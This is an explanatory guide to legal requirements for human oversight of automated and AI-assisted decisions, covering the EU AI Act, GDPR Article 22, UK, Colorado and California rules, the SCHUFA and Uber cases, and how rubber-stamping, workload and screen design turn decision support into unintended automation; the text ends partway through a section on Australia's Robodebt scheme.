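# Human Oversight Requirements for AI Decisions: What Reviewers Must Understand, How to Test Them, and How to Prevent Unintended Automation

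## What human oversight of AI decisions is and which rules require it

Human oversight of AI decisions means giving a person the task and the means to monitor what an AI system recommends or decides and to step in when it is wrong. Lawmakers in the EU, the UK and parts of North America require it in some form for high-impact decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a benefit, a loan, a job or medical treatment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Names for this person in the literature include operator, overseer, human in the loop and, most plainly, reviewer.

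Take a welfare office. A woman applies for housing support and declares her monthly income. The office's software compares her declaration with payroll records, finds that the two disagree, and returns "refuse". The company that developed the software is the provider, and the office, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer. Now, the payroll record may be wrong, or a month of overtime may have inflated it. Whether anyone finds out depends a good deal on where the office has put its reviewer:

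- She may decide, with the system's advice. She opens the file, sees the recommendation beside the payslips, and writes the decision herself. This is decision support.
- She may approve each output before it takes effect. The software drafts the refusal letter, and the letter waits in a queue until she clicks.
- She may monitor, and intervene when needed. The software sends the letters on its own, and she watches the stream and can stop or reverse a refusal.

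How close the person is to the decision does not reliably predict how strong each of these safeguards is, so the monitor is not necessarily the weakest.

### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies oversight arrangements by the reviewer's causal role in the decision. A human in the loop has a *constitutive* role, like a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without her. A human on the loop has a *corrective* role, like a switch, because the process produces decisions by default and she can only prevent, change or override them. By this test, the reviewer who takes advice and the reviewer who approves letters are both in the loop, while the monitor is on the loop.

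On a well-known scale of automation from 2000, the computer at level 5 acts only if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. If the reviewer is off sick, a level 5 system therefore carries out none of its decisions, while a level 6 system carries out all of them. This difference is easy to miss because the levels are adjacent.

Human reviewers also differ in when they act. A *synchronous* reviewer can intervene before a particular decision takes effect, however long the wait. For example, if an office holds refusals until Friday and then sends those the reviewer hasn't pulled, the review is still synchronous. An *asynchronous* reviewer audits past decisions, such as last month's refusals, and adjusts the system. This helps future applicants but does not by itself help those who have already received a refusal. An *anticipatory* reviewer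 sets limits beforehand, such as a rule that the software may never refuse someone whose income records conflict, and revises them with experience.

So why isn't a gate automatically an overseer? Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. Being a gate supplies none of that. A reviewer with four hundred refusals to clear before lunch is indispensable to every one of them, and a rubber stamp on a spring could do her job. An office in this state has *unintended automation*: the system in fact decides, although nobody chose or approved that. Data protection law has a related category, the *solely automated decision*, which is one taken without *meaningful human involvement*, even if a person clicked a button. Involvement is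 meaningful when the reviewer is able, informed and authorised to change the outcome before it takes effect. (How regulators and courts test for this is a subject of its own.)

The gate position can even hinder oversight. The approver is part of the process she is supposed to check, and Baum and Laux warn of role conflicts and of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output and look too little for contrary evidence. They also ask whether she could have reached the same judgement without the system. A judge who weighs a risk score against his own reading of the case could. Their harder example is a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care. After long use, her sense of which patients are in danger comes from the system's own predictions, so although she can override any alert, she is checking the system with ideas she learned from it.

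Baum and Laux go further and make oversight a switch role by definition. This seems too neat as a reading of the law, though they say they are not trying to explain the EU AI Act's own terms. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the Act's oversight provision, expressly includes systems that give recommendations for people to decide on, where the overseer will often be the person deciding. It even requires a gate for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, such as by their faces). With some exceptions for policing and border control, the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. Baum and Laux would answer that the person in these cases holds two roles at once, which is coherent but makes their definition less useful. They are still right that requiring a person to act before a decision goes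 out does not by itself show that anyone is checking it.

The EDPS judges oversight by its results rather than by the reviewer's position. It calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The easiest measure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of system outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is hard to interpret, because a reviewer who rejects nothing may not be paying attention, or the system may have been right. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, is a more direct measure of effective oversight. Calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and one way to know is to place *seeded cases*, test cases with a known error, among the real ones.

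### Checking a machine that does the job better

The awkwardness of the reviewer's job predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in process plants and flight decks, where designers regarded human operators as unreliable and automated what they could. This left operators with whatever the designers had not worked out how to automate, much of which was monitoring.

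A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge concluded that this gives the human monitor "an impossible task", for two reasons. First, to notice an error, the operator must know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or displays. Second, when the rules for a decision are fully specified, a computer applies them faster than a person can, to more variables and by more exact criteria, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear which answer to accept when the two differ.

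Bainbridge, citing vigilance studies from 1950, noted that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy figures without paying attention to them.

Not all of the argument applies to a welfare office. A plant operator may have only seconds, whereas the reviewer of a benefit claim can spend an hour with the payslips if her manager allows it. She can also find facts that the software lacks, such as overtime that a phone call might reveal. She can't repeat the software's calculation and vouch for it, but she can look for what it left out. Offices also don't always buy software because it is better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which restates Bainbridge's ironies, gives the motive as doing the job more reliably "or cheaper", and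 a system that an office chose for its price may well be worse than the person checking it.

Reviewing takes practice, though, and Bainbridge's warning about plant operators applies equally to office reviewers. Skill and knowledge fade when people don't use them, and a reviewer who only monitors a system gets few chances to use hers, and even fewer as the system improves. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

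### Which rules apply, and from when

The rules on human oversight differ in legal force. The EU, UK, Colorado and California texts are legislation. The main US federal text, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), is an instruction from the White House budget office to federal agencies. Agencies must follow it, but it creates no rights for the public. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is also a government's order to its own departments. The EDPS document is guidance only and disclaims any legal interpretation.

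The rules also differ in whether adding a human reviewer takes a decision outside their scope. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", so it doesn't apply when a person plays a real part in the decision. Under OMB's M-25-21, an AI use is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, with or without human oversight.

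In the EU, the most detailed oversight duties do not apply yet. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to do so. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for systems embedded in products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both Articles 14 and 26.

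| Rule | What it covers | Legal force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers' design of high-risk systems for human oversight | EU regulation | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (in products) |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers' duties, including the choice of overseers | EU regulation | Same dates |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | EU regulation | 25 May 2018 |
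| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated "significant decisions"; safeguards include human intervention | UK statute | 5 February 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies' high-impact AI, outside national security systems | Binds agencies; no public rights | 3 April 2025, with 365 days to document the minimum practices |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments' automated administrative decisions | Binds departments; not a statute | 1 April 2019, with compliance from 1 April 2020 |
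| Colorado SB 26-189 | "Consequential decisions" in seven areas, from jobs to public benefits | State statute; attorney general enforces | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Employers' disciplinary and termination decisions | State statute; Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce | 1 July 2027 |

Suppose the woman receives the refusal letter in December 2026. In an EU country, she can invoke Article 22 if the software alone made the decision, but Article 14 won't protect her for another year. In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced the old Article 22, and she can obtain human intervention and contest the decision if no person was meaningfully involved in it. If the office belongs to a US federal agency, OMB presumes that using AI to decide on benefits is high-impact, and the agency must offer her a timely human review and a chance to appeal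 "when appropriate".

The two state laws would come too late for her. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a person can ask for human review after an adverse outcome, and the deployer must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable", but only for decisions made from January 2027. That date was uncertain when the governor signed the act in May, because a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). From July 2027, the California law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. It does not cover benefit claims.

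## Working out whether a decision counts as automated

The woman who received the refusal letter has one set of rights if the office's software alone made the decision and another if a person really took part, so somebody has to work out which it was. EU and UK law phrase the test differently, but it comes down to three questions, which are easiest to ask in this order:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
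2. Does the decision have a legal effect on that person, or a similarly serious one?
3. Did a person really take part before the decision took effect?

The special rules on automated decisions don't apply if there is no decision or if the decision has only a slight effect, but the rest of data protection law still does. A serious decision was solely automated if it took effect without anyone really taking part.

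The legal consequences depend on the country. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, and the EU Court of Justice reads this as a ban that holds even if nobody complains. The ban applies unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by EU or national law, or has the person's explicit consent. On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced the ban with rules that Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes as more permissive. UK organisations may now automate serious decisions if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the outcome, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. A lender that wrongly believes a person makes its decisions may therefore be making them unlawfully in Germany, while in the UK it has more likely failed to offer the required safeguards.

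### Is there a decision, and is it serious enough?

Neither law defines "decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* interprets a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage their rights. Under this reading, a lettings platform makes a decision when it blocks a lease after weighing someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payments. A payment system that rejects a type of card isn't making a decision, because the business chose which cards to accept and the system only applies that rule.

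Suppose a taxi company's software suspends any driver whose average rating falls below 4.5 stars. A manager could use this exception for simple rules to argue that he made the decision when he picked 4.5, and that the software only applies it. But the ICO also says that designing or building a system isn't meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. The two positions are consistent only if the exception is limited to rules that, like the card rule, don't evaluate anybody. A star rating evaluates the driver, so suspending him for it is a decision. The housing office's software also makes a decision when it compares a woman's declaration with her payroll record and draws a conclusion about her.

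A legal effect is one on a person's legal status or rights. The ICO's examples include benefits, visas, tax bills and fines. They also include *approving* access to a public service, so an office that automates its approvals and sends only the refusals to a reviewer is still making solely automated decisions. (Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the parallel rules for law enforcement cover only adverse effects.)

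"Similarly significant" effects are harder to identify. Automatically refusing an online credit application has such an effect, and so does setting a factory worker's pay for each shift by algorithm. Recommending a film usually doesn't. For decisions in between, the answer can differ from person to person. A frozen bank account is a crisis for someone whose rent is due tomorrow, but only a nuisance to someone with a second account. The ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation is confident it can tell these people apart.

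### When a score is already the decision

Many systems only produce a number, which someone else uses to decide whether to refuse a person. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21, about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied information to the businesses that did.

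The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. SCHUFA would know, but it wouldn't have to explain because it hadn't made the decision. Treating the score as the decision gives SCHUFA the duty to explain it.

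A credit score counts as an automated decision if nobody took part in producing it and the bank clerk who sees it habitually follows it, even though she is the one who refuses the loan. If she instead weighs the score against the applicant's payslips, and often lends in spite of it, the score remains advice.

The Court didn't define "strongly". Refusals in almost all low-scoring cases are enough, but it is unclear whether refusals in two-thirds of them would be. Oddly, the provider of a score can't tell from its own software whether it is making decisions. That depends on how its customers use the score, so it has to ask them.

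British courts may take the judgment into account but needn't follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU. The ICO's definition of a decision seems wide enough to cover a score anyway, because it includes conclusions that merely influence what others do.

### Did a person take part in time?

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU regulators' 2018 guidelines, under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decisions are still solely automated.

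The UK has put a similar idea into statute. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits such as reliability or health. The law doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying what does and doesn't qualify.

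A different section of the same Act sets a weaker test for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. It treats a decision as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An intelligence officer who could have intervened but never did would therefore meet this test, whereas a housing officer who did the same would not satisfy Article 22A, which requires actual involvement.

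The ICO's draft fills in the word "meaningful" with five criteria. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

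Ability and authority are separate items because a reviewer can have one without the other. She may have an override button on her screen but a manager who has told her not to use it. Or she may have full authority over a letter but be unable to change it because it was sent an hour ago.

Reviewers may also struggle to take the relevant factors into account, because the system may have narrowed them before they see the case. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a civil servant with a background in social work who might once have assessed a family's finances by talking with them at home. Now the civil servant and the family both depend on an online form, and some families' situations are too complicated for a form. A reviewer who sees only the form can check how the system processed it but can't tell what information the form left out.

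The criteria are not exhaustive, and the ICO expects the reviewer to apply them to every decision. That has some blunt consequences for common arrangements:

- *Spot checks are not enough.* If an office checks one refusal in ten, the other nine have had no human involvement. Sampling is still useful. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests it for audits, with 10% of logs as an example rate. But an audit of a tenth of the decisions doesn't reclassify the rest.
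- *Review after the event is too late.* The person must act before the organisation applies the decision, while she can still change it.
- *Designing the system is not involvement*, however carefully the designers thought about the people it would affect.
- *Typing in the data is not involvement either*, if the system then decides on its own.

The ICO also gives an example that counts as meaningful human involvement: an employer's clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This case is fairly easy because the manager is assumed to have made the decision. A manager who received sixty names and signed sixty warnings in one afternoon would have the same formal role, but might not be meaningfully involved. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO found that many recruiters described tools as decision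 support when there was often no meaningful human involvement.

All of this is still a draft. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work on 30 September, as announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The previous guidance stays available until the final version replaces it, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) gave the expected date as later in 2026. An organisation that meets the five criteria now is following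 the best available statement of the regulator's views, but the wording may change.

### Uber with no reviewer, and Uber with one

Two sets of proceedings against Uber in the Netherlands show how regulators and courts apply the test. In one, the regulator found that no human was involved in the decisions. In the other, Uber said its reviewers were involved, and the court examined what they had contributed.

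Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved and how passengers rated them. It looked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours to raise the fare or trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete. According to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the board of EU data protection regulators, the system temporarily deactivated a driver's account for suspected fraud or a rating that was too low. It permanently deactivated the account if ratings stayed low. Drivers could not take rides or earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

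The case against Uber began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the CNIL, the French regulator. It then went to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

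The regulator's reasoning follows the three questions closely. Each deactivation was a decision about a driver, it was serious because it cut off his income, and nobody took part in making it. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It says Uber has since stopped both violations.

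Uber disputes much of this, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber says its policies include human reviews and a chance for drivers to dispute suspensions. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never made one permanent without a human review. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

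Uber's records ought to settle whether software permanently deactivated drivers. The number of drivers affects the size of the fine but not whether the decisions were automated, because Article 22 protects each person separately. Human review before a *permanent* ban doesn't make the earlier temporary suspension any less automated, because the suspension had already taken effect when the reviewer opened the file. The argument that the suspensions were brief is stronger. A ten-minute block probably isn't "similarly significant", but a two-week block surely is for someone who lives on the fares. The threshold is still unclear, and an appeal court might have to set it. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 the EDPB recorded no final judgment.

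The other proceedings ended in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against Uber and against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud and wanted to know how Uber had reached that conclusion. The GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the logic behind decisions that fall under Article 22, so the court had to decide whether the account deactivations did.

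Uber argued that the deactivations did not count as automated decisions because employees on a specialist team had examined the cases and made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part amounted to much more than a purely symbolic act, and it treated the deactivations as automated. In the Ola case, the court required the company to explain its use of automated profiles, including a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

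Adding a person may not have been enough for Uber to avoid the 2026 fine. In the earlier case, Uber said it had human reviewers and still lost. The appeal court based its finding on what Uber had managed to prove, and did not find that everyone on the team approved decisions without properly reviewing them. A company with careful reviewers could lose in the same way if it has no evidence of what they do.

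### California's middle category

EU and UK law sort decisions into two groups, solely automated and everything else. California's SB 947 adds a category in between. The bill's text, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, bars employers from relying "solely" on a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If it relies on the output less than that, neither rule applies.

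The act defines neither word. "Solely" presumably covers a dismissal that nobody looked at, and perhaps one that somebody signed without reading. "Primarily" presumably means that the output was the main reason, though not the only one. An employer unsure whether its decision fits either word has an incentive to be careful, because the act puts the burden of proof on it. In proceedings over these duties, once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice.

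The corroboration rule gives the reviewer a veto, at least on paper. The employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it.

The rule is much weaker on what the reviewer has to look at. She may use personnel files, an employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, but she may instead use the "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS is the act's term for the system). Suppose a warehouse system calculates from scanner records that a packer was idle for an hour and a half. The reviewer adds up the gaps in the same records and gets the same total. She has checked only the arithmetic, which was the part least likely to be wrong. If the scanner's battery had died and caused the gap, she would still confirm the system's mistake.

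The act also sets no standard for the reviewer's training, which is one of the ICO's five criteria. A Californian employer could therefore meet the corroboration duty with a review that a UK regulator would not regard as meaningful involvement. However, if the Californian employer relied primarily on the system, it must tell the employee so in writing when it informs her of the decision, even though a human corroborated it. A UK employee might not be told, because the UK's rules on automated decisions, including the duty to inform her, do not apply when a human review counts as meaningful.

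### Presuming automation

The EDPS goes further than any of these laws. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises deployers to presume that the decisions are automated, and to arrange the effective oversight that a system running without people would need. The EDPS reasons that if someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person signs the decision.

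The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham police in England deployed in 2017. The tool rated suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers decided between custody and rehabilitation. The EDPS writes that in practice officers frequently followed the tool.

One objection is that this would cover useful advice tools, which people rely on heavily because they are good. A pharmacist who heeds nearly every warning about dangerous drug combinations is doing her job properly, and it would be perverse if the most reliable software required the most paperwork. California's governor made a related complaint in October 2025 when he vetoed SB 7, a forerunner of SB 947. In his veto message, quoted in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), he objected to notification duties for businesses using "even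 the most innocuous tools". SB 947 dropped the earlier bill's advance notice and requires notice only after a decision that relied primarily on a system.

The objection would be serious if the presumption were a legal rule with a ban attached, but it creates only a duty of care to check that the oversight works. The EDPS says expressly that it is not declaring recommendation systems to be automated decision-making. For the pharmacist's software, the check might mean testing now and then whether she notices a wrong warning. This takes some effort, but little compared with the harm of a missed error in a prescription. The presumption isn't needed for software that suggests a better opening sentence for a letter, because no high-impact decision depends on the suggestion.

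In EU law, the objection has more force against the SCHUFA judgment than against the EDPS. The judgment's "draws strongly" and the EDPS's "rely heavily" describe much the same behaviour, but the judgment applies Article 22's ban to it. A provider can therefore come under Article 22 simply because its scores are so reliable that banks nearly always follow them. The scores then count as decisions that need a contract, a law or consent to justify them. The Court accepted this because a person refused a loan needs an explanation whether or not the score was reliable, and that seems right.

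Organisations can start work with the EDPS's May 2026 checklist before they settle whether a decision counts as automated. Its basic controls, such as training users and giving affected people a way to appeal, apply to any system whose "decisions, or recommendations," may affect individuals. Further controls, including workload limits and the authority to halt the system, apply where operators supervise the system and can intervene. The checklist also allows lighter controls where the risk is lower, which partly addresses the concern about harmless tools.

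### Three cases

A university's software scores 900 applications for a hardship grant towards living costs. An officer reads the 150 files with the highest scores, with the students' letters in front of her, and chooses 60. The 750 applicants with lower scores receive a refusal by email.

The officer decided the 150 cases she read, but the software decided the other 750, because nobody opened those files before the emails went out. The software's refusals are solely automated in both the EU and the UK. The officer's work on other cases doesn't change that. The effect is also serious, because losing the money could well force a student to leave.

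A loan officer at a credit union in Spain sees a risk score from an outside agency beside each applicant's bank statements. She phones applicants whose statements puzzle her and writes down her reasons before she decides. Last year she lent to 70 of the 200 applicants she would have refused if she had followed the score.

Her decisions are not solely automated. She also doesn't draw strongly on the agency's score in the SCHUFA sense, since she departs from it in more than a third of the cases where it recommends refusal. The score therefore remains advice. If she had lent to none of the 200, an override rate of zero wouldn't by itself prove that her decisions were automated, but the credit union would have to show in some other way that her reading of the statements could have changed the result.

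A warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because his scanner was idle for 94 minutes on Tuesday. The HR manager opens the scanner log, confirms the 94 minutes and signs the dismissal. She doesn't ask his supervisor, who had sent him to unload a lorry.

In California, from July 2027, the employer could argue that it relied on the system primarily and that the manager corroborated the output with the system's own data, as the act allows. The packer's side would answer that the manager added nothing, so the employer relied on the system solely. The act doesn't settle this. In the UK, the dismissal is probably solely automated under the ICO's draft. The manager acted in time and could have refused to sign, but she ignored the most relevant fact and apparently didn't understand that a scanner can't record work done without it. The employer would no doubt cite the ICO's example of the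 manager who reviews the clocking-in data and issues a warning. If she had phoned the supervisor, the decision would have been human in both places, and very likely different.

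## How decision support becomes automation without anyone choosing it

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers talked to the ICO about the software they use to recruit. Most believed they had decision support, with the software scoring candidates and a manager choosing between them. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concludes that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

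The employers' software analysed written applications and skills tests and gave each candidate a "fit" score, using weights set by the recruiter. Managers saw the scores on a dashboard and picked people for the next stage by hand, so the employers' view seemed reasonable. But according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates.

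The employers had volunteered, and the ICO didn't audit them. It looked at their processes but not at outcomes, so nobody knows how many good candidates they turned away. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than the rest, though this is a guess. If they are, the problem is more common than the report suggests.

The mistake has practical consequences for candidates. The ICO's *Key findings* describes employers who had none of the legal safeguards for automated decisions in place, because they didn't think they were making any. For the same reason, they hadn't fully told candidates what was happening. (Many did have an ordinary procedure for contesting a rejection, which is a start.)

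It also makes official statistics hard to trust. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported making automated decisions in 2024, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that automated decisions really are rare because people remain involved. Its own recruitment findings undermine that inference, since employers that don't know they are automating decisions can't report it.

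### Rubber stamps and ready-made answers

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this state *quasi-automation*, in which a person takes part only to rubber-stamp what a system has in effect decided. One of his examples is border police who search airline passengers picked out by software. Officers can in theory ignore the software, but Wagner argues that they are very unlikely to, partly because the police use the results of each search to check and adjust the system. His evidence for this is thin, as it rests partly on conversations with people who know the field. The officer is still personally liable for a wrongful search, while the software's developers are not. Wagner suspects that organisations sometimes keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame or to reassure the public.

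A decision can become automated without a motive like that. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) argues that designers often automate human decision-making when they mean to support it. Many tools do the analysis and present a recommendation, often with an explanation. The person then starts from that recommendation and checks whether it is plausible, instead of working out the answer themselves.

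Holmberg and colleagues based this argument on earlier research and ran no experiment of their own. The argument does explain why the recruiters were so confident. They still made the final selection, which is the part of a decision that everyone can see, although the software had taken over the analysis that preceded it.

### A ranking decides which files get opened

The ICO illustrates the most common route to unintended automation with an employer whose software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's colour and answers, and she has been trained to review all the scores. She concentrates on the greens, may read some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, so they are solely automated.

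Suppose 1,000 people apply to this employer. The manager reads every green file and 100 of the amber ones, then selects everyone left on the list and clicks "reject".

| Colour | Applicants | Files read | Rejected unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Amber | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Red | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

The employer's records list 1,000 decisions under the manager's name, but she reviewed only 250 of them. The software made the other 750, which she approved with a click.

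In the amber group, a person may have decided one application and a machine another with the same score, only because one appeared higher on the screen. The applicant whose application nobody read is entitled to the UK's safeguards for automated decisions, but the employer probably can't tell her so because it doesn't know whose application went unread.

The manager would also struggle to discover that the software is wrong. If one in twenty of its red ratings is a mistake, she has turned away 30 people she should have considered, and she will never meet them. She only opens files that the software rated at least fairly well, so after a few rounds of hiring she may sincerely report that its recommendations are good.

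Adding a pass mark doesn't prevent unintended automation. In one scenario in the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, software rejects everyone below a minimum score and ranks the rest. Managers interview the top candidates face to face, and a manager rejects the others by hand without considering every application. The ICO treats both groups of rejections as automated, so only the candidates who are interviewed get a human decision.

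### Too many cases, and a button that clears them

Managers skip files mostly because there are too many. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. The ICO noticed that the conflict between saving time and reviewing properly was greatest when employers rejected people. This makes sense because an interview takes an hour of the employer's time, so somebody reads the file first, whereas a rejection takes almost no time.

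Other reviewers have even less time. Wagner cites an estimate by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He also describes Facebook content moderators who had a few seconds per post.

Automation caused by rising volume is especially easy to miss because nothing else has to change. An office with two reviewers may review every refusal properly in January, when there are forty a week, but be unable to do so by June, when there are four hundred. The software, written procedure and job titles stay the same, so anyone who audits the procedure will still find a human review in it.

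The design of the screen can then complete the shift to automation. A "reject all remaining" button lets a reviewer decide hundreds of cases with one click. A default has a subtler effect. If the screen opens with "refuse" already selected, the reviewer can agree by pressing Enter, but to disagree she may have to change the setting, choose a reason code and write a paragraph. The designer probably only meant to save her some typing. The log entry is the same whether or not she read the file before pressing Enter.

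### A score starts doing a different job

The ICO audited developers of recruitment tools in 2024 and found that many hadn't designed or marketed their suitability scores for making decisions. Its later work with employers suggests that they use the scores to make decisions anyway.

The same score can be good enough for one use and not for another. Suppose an employer uses a rough score to decide which job applications to read *first*. If the score wrongly places a strong candidate near the bottom, her application is only read later. If the employer stops reading after the first 250, the same error means she loses her chance at the job. The software's mistakes now do more harm, even though it is as accurate as before, and the developer may never have tested it for this use.

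The change rarely comes up for approval because nobody buys or installs anything. A manager treats the reading order as a shortlist during a busy week. This works well enough, and the next manager learns the job from her.

### Robodebt: cutting the check to save money

In the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of welfare benefits from 2015 onwards, officials deliberately removed the human step rather than losing it gradually.

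*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a 2023 post on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the overview of the official inquiry's report, which describes the older system. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with tax office records. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person, and if necessary required the employer to give more detailed pay information. The department did not claim any debt until the officer had done this.

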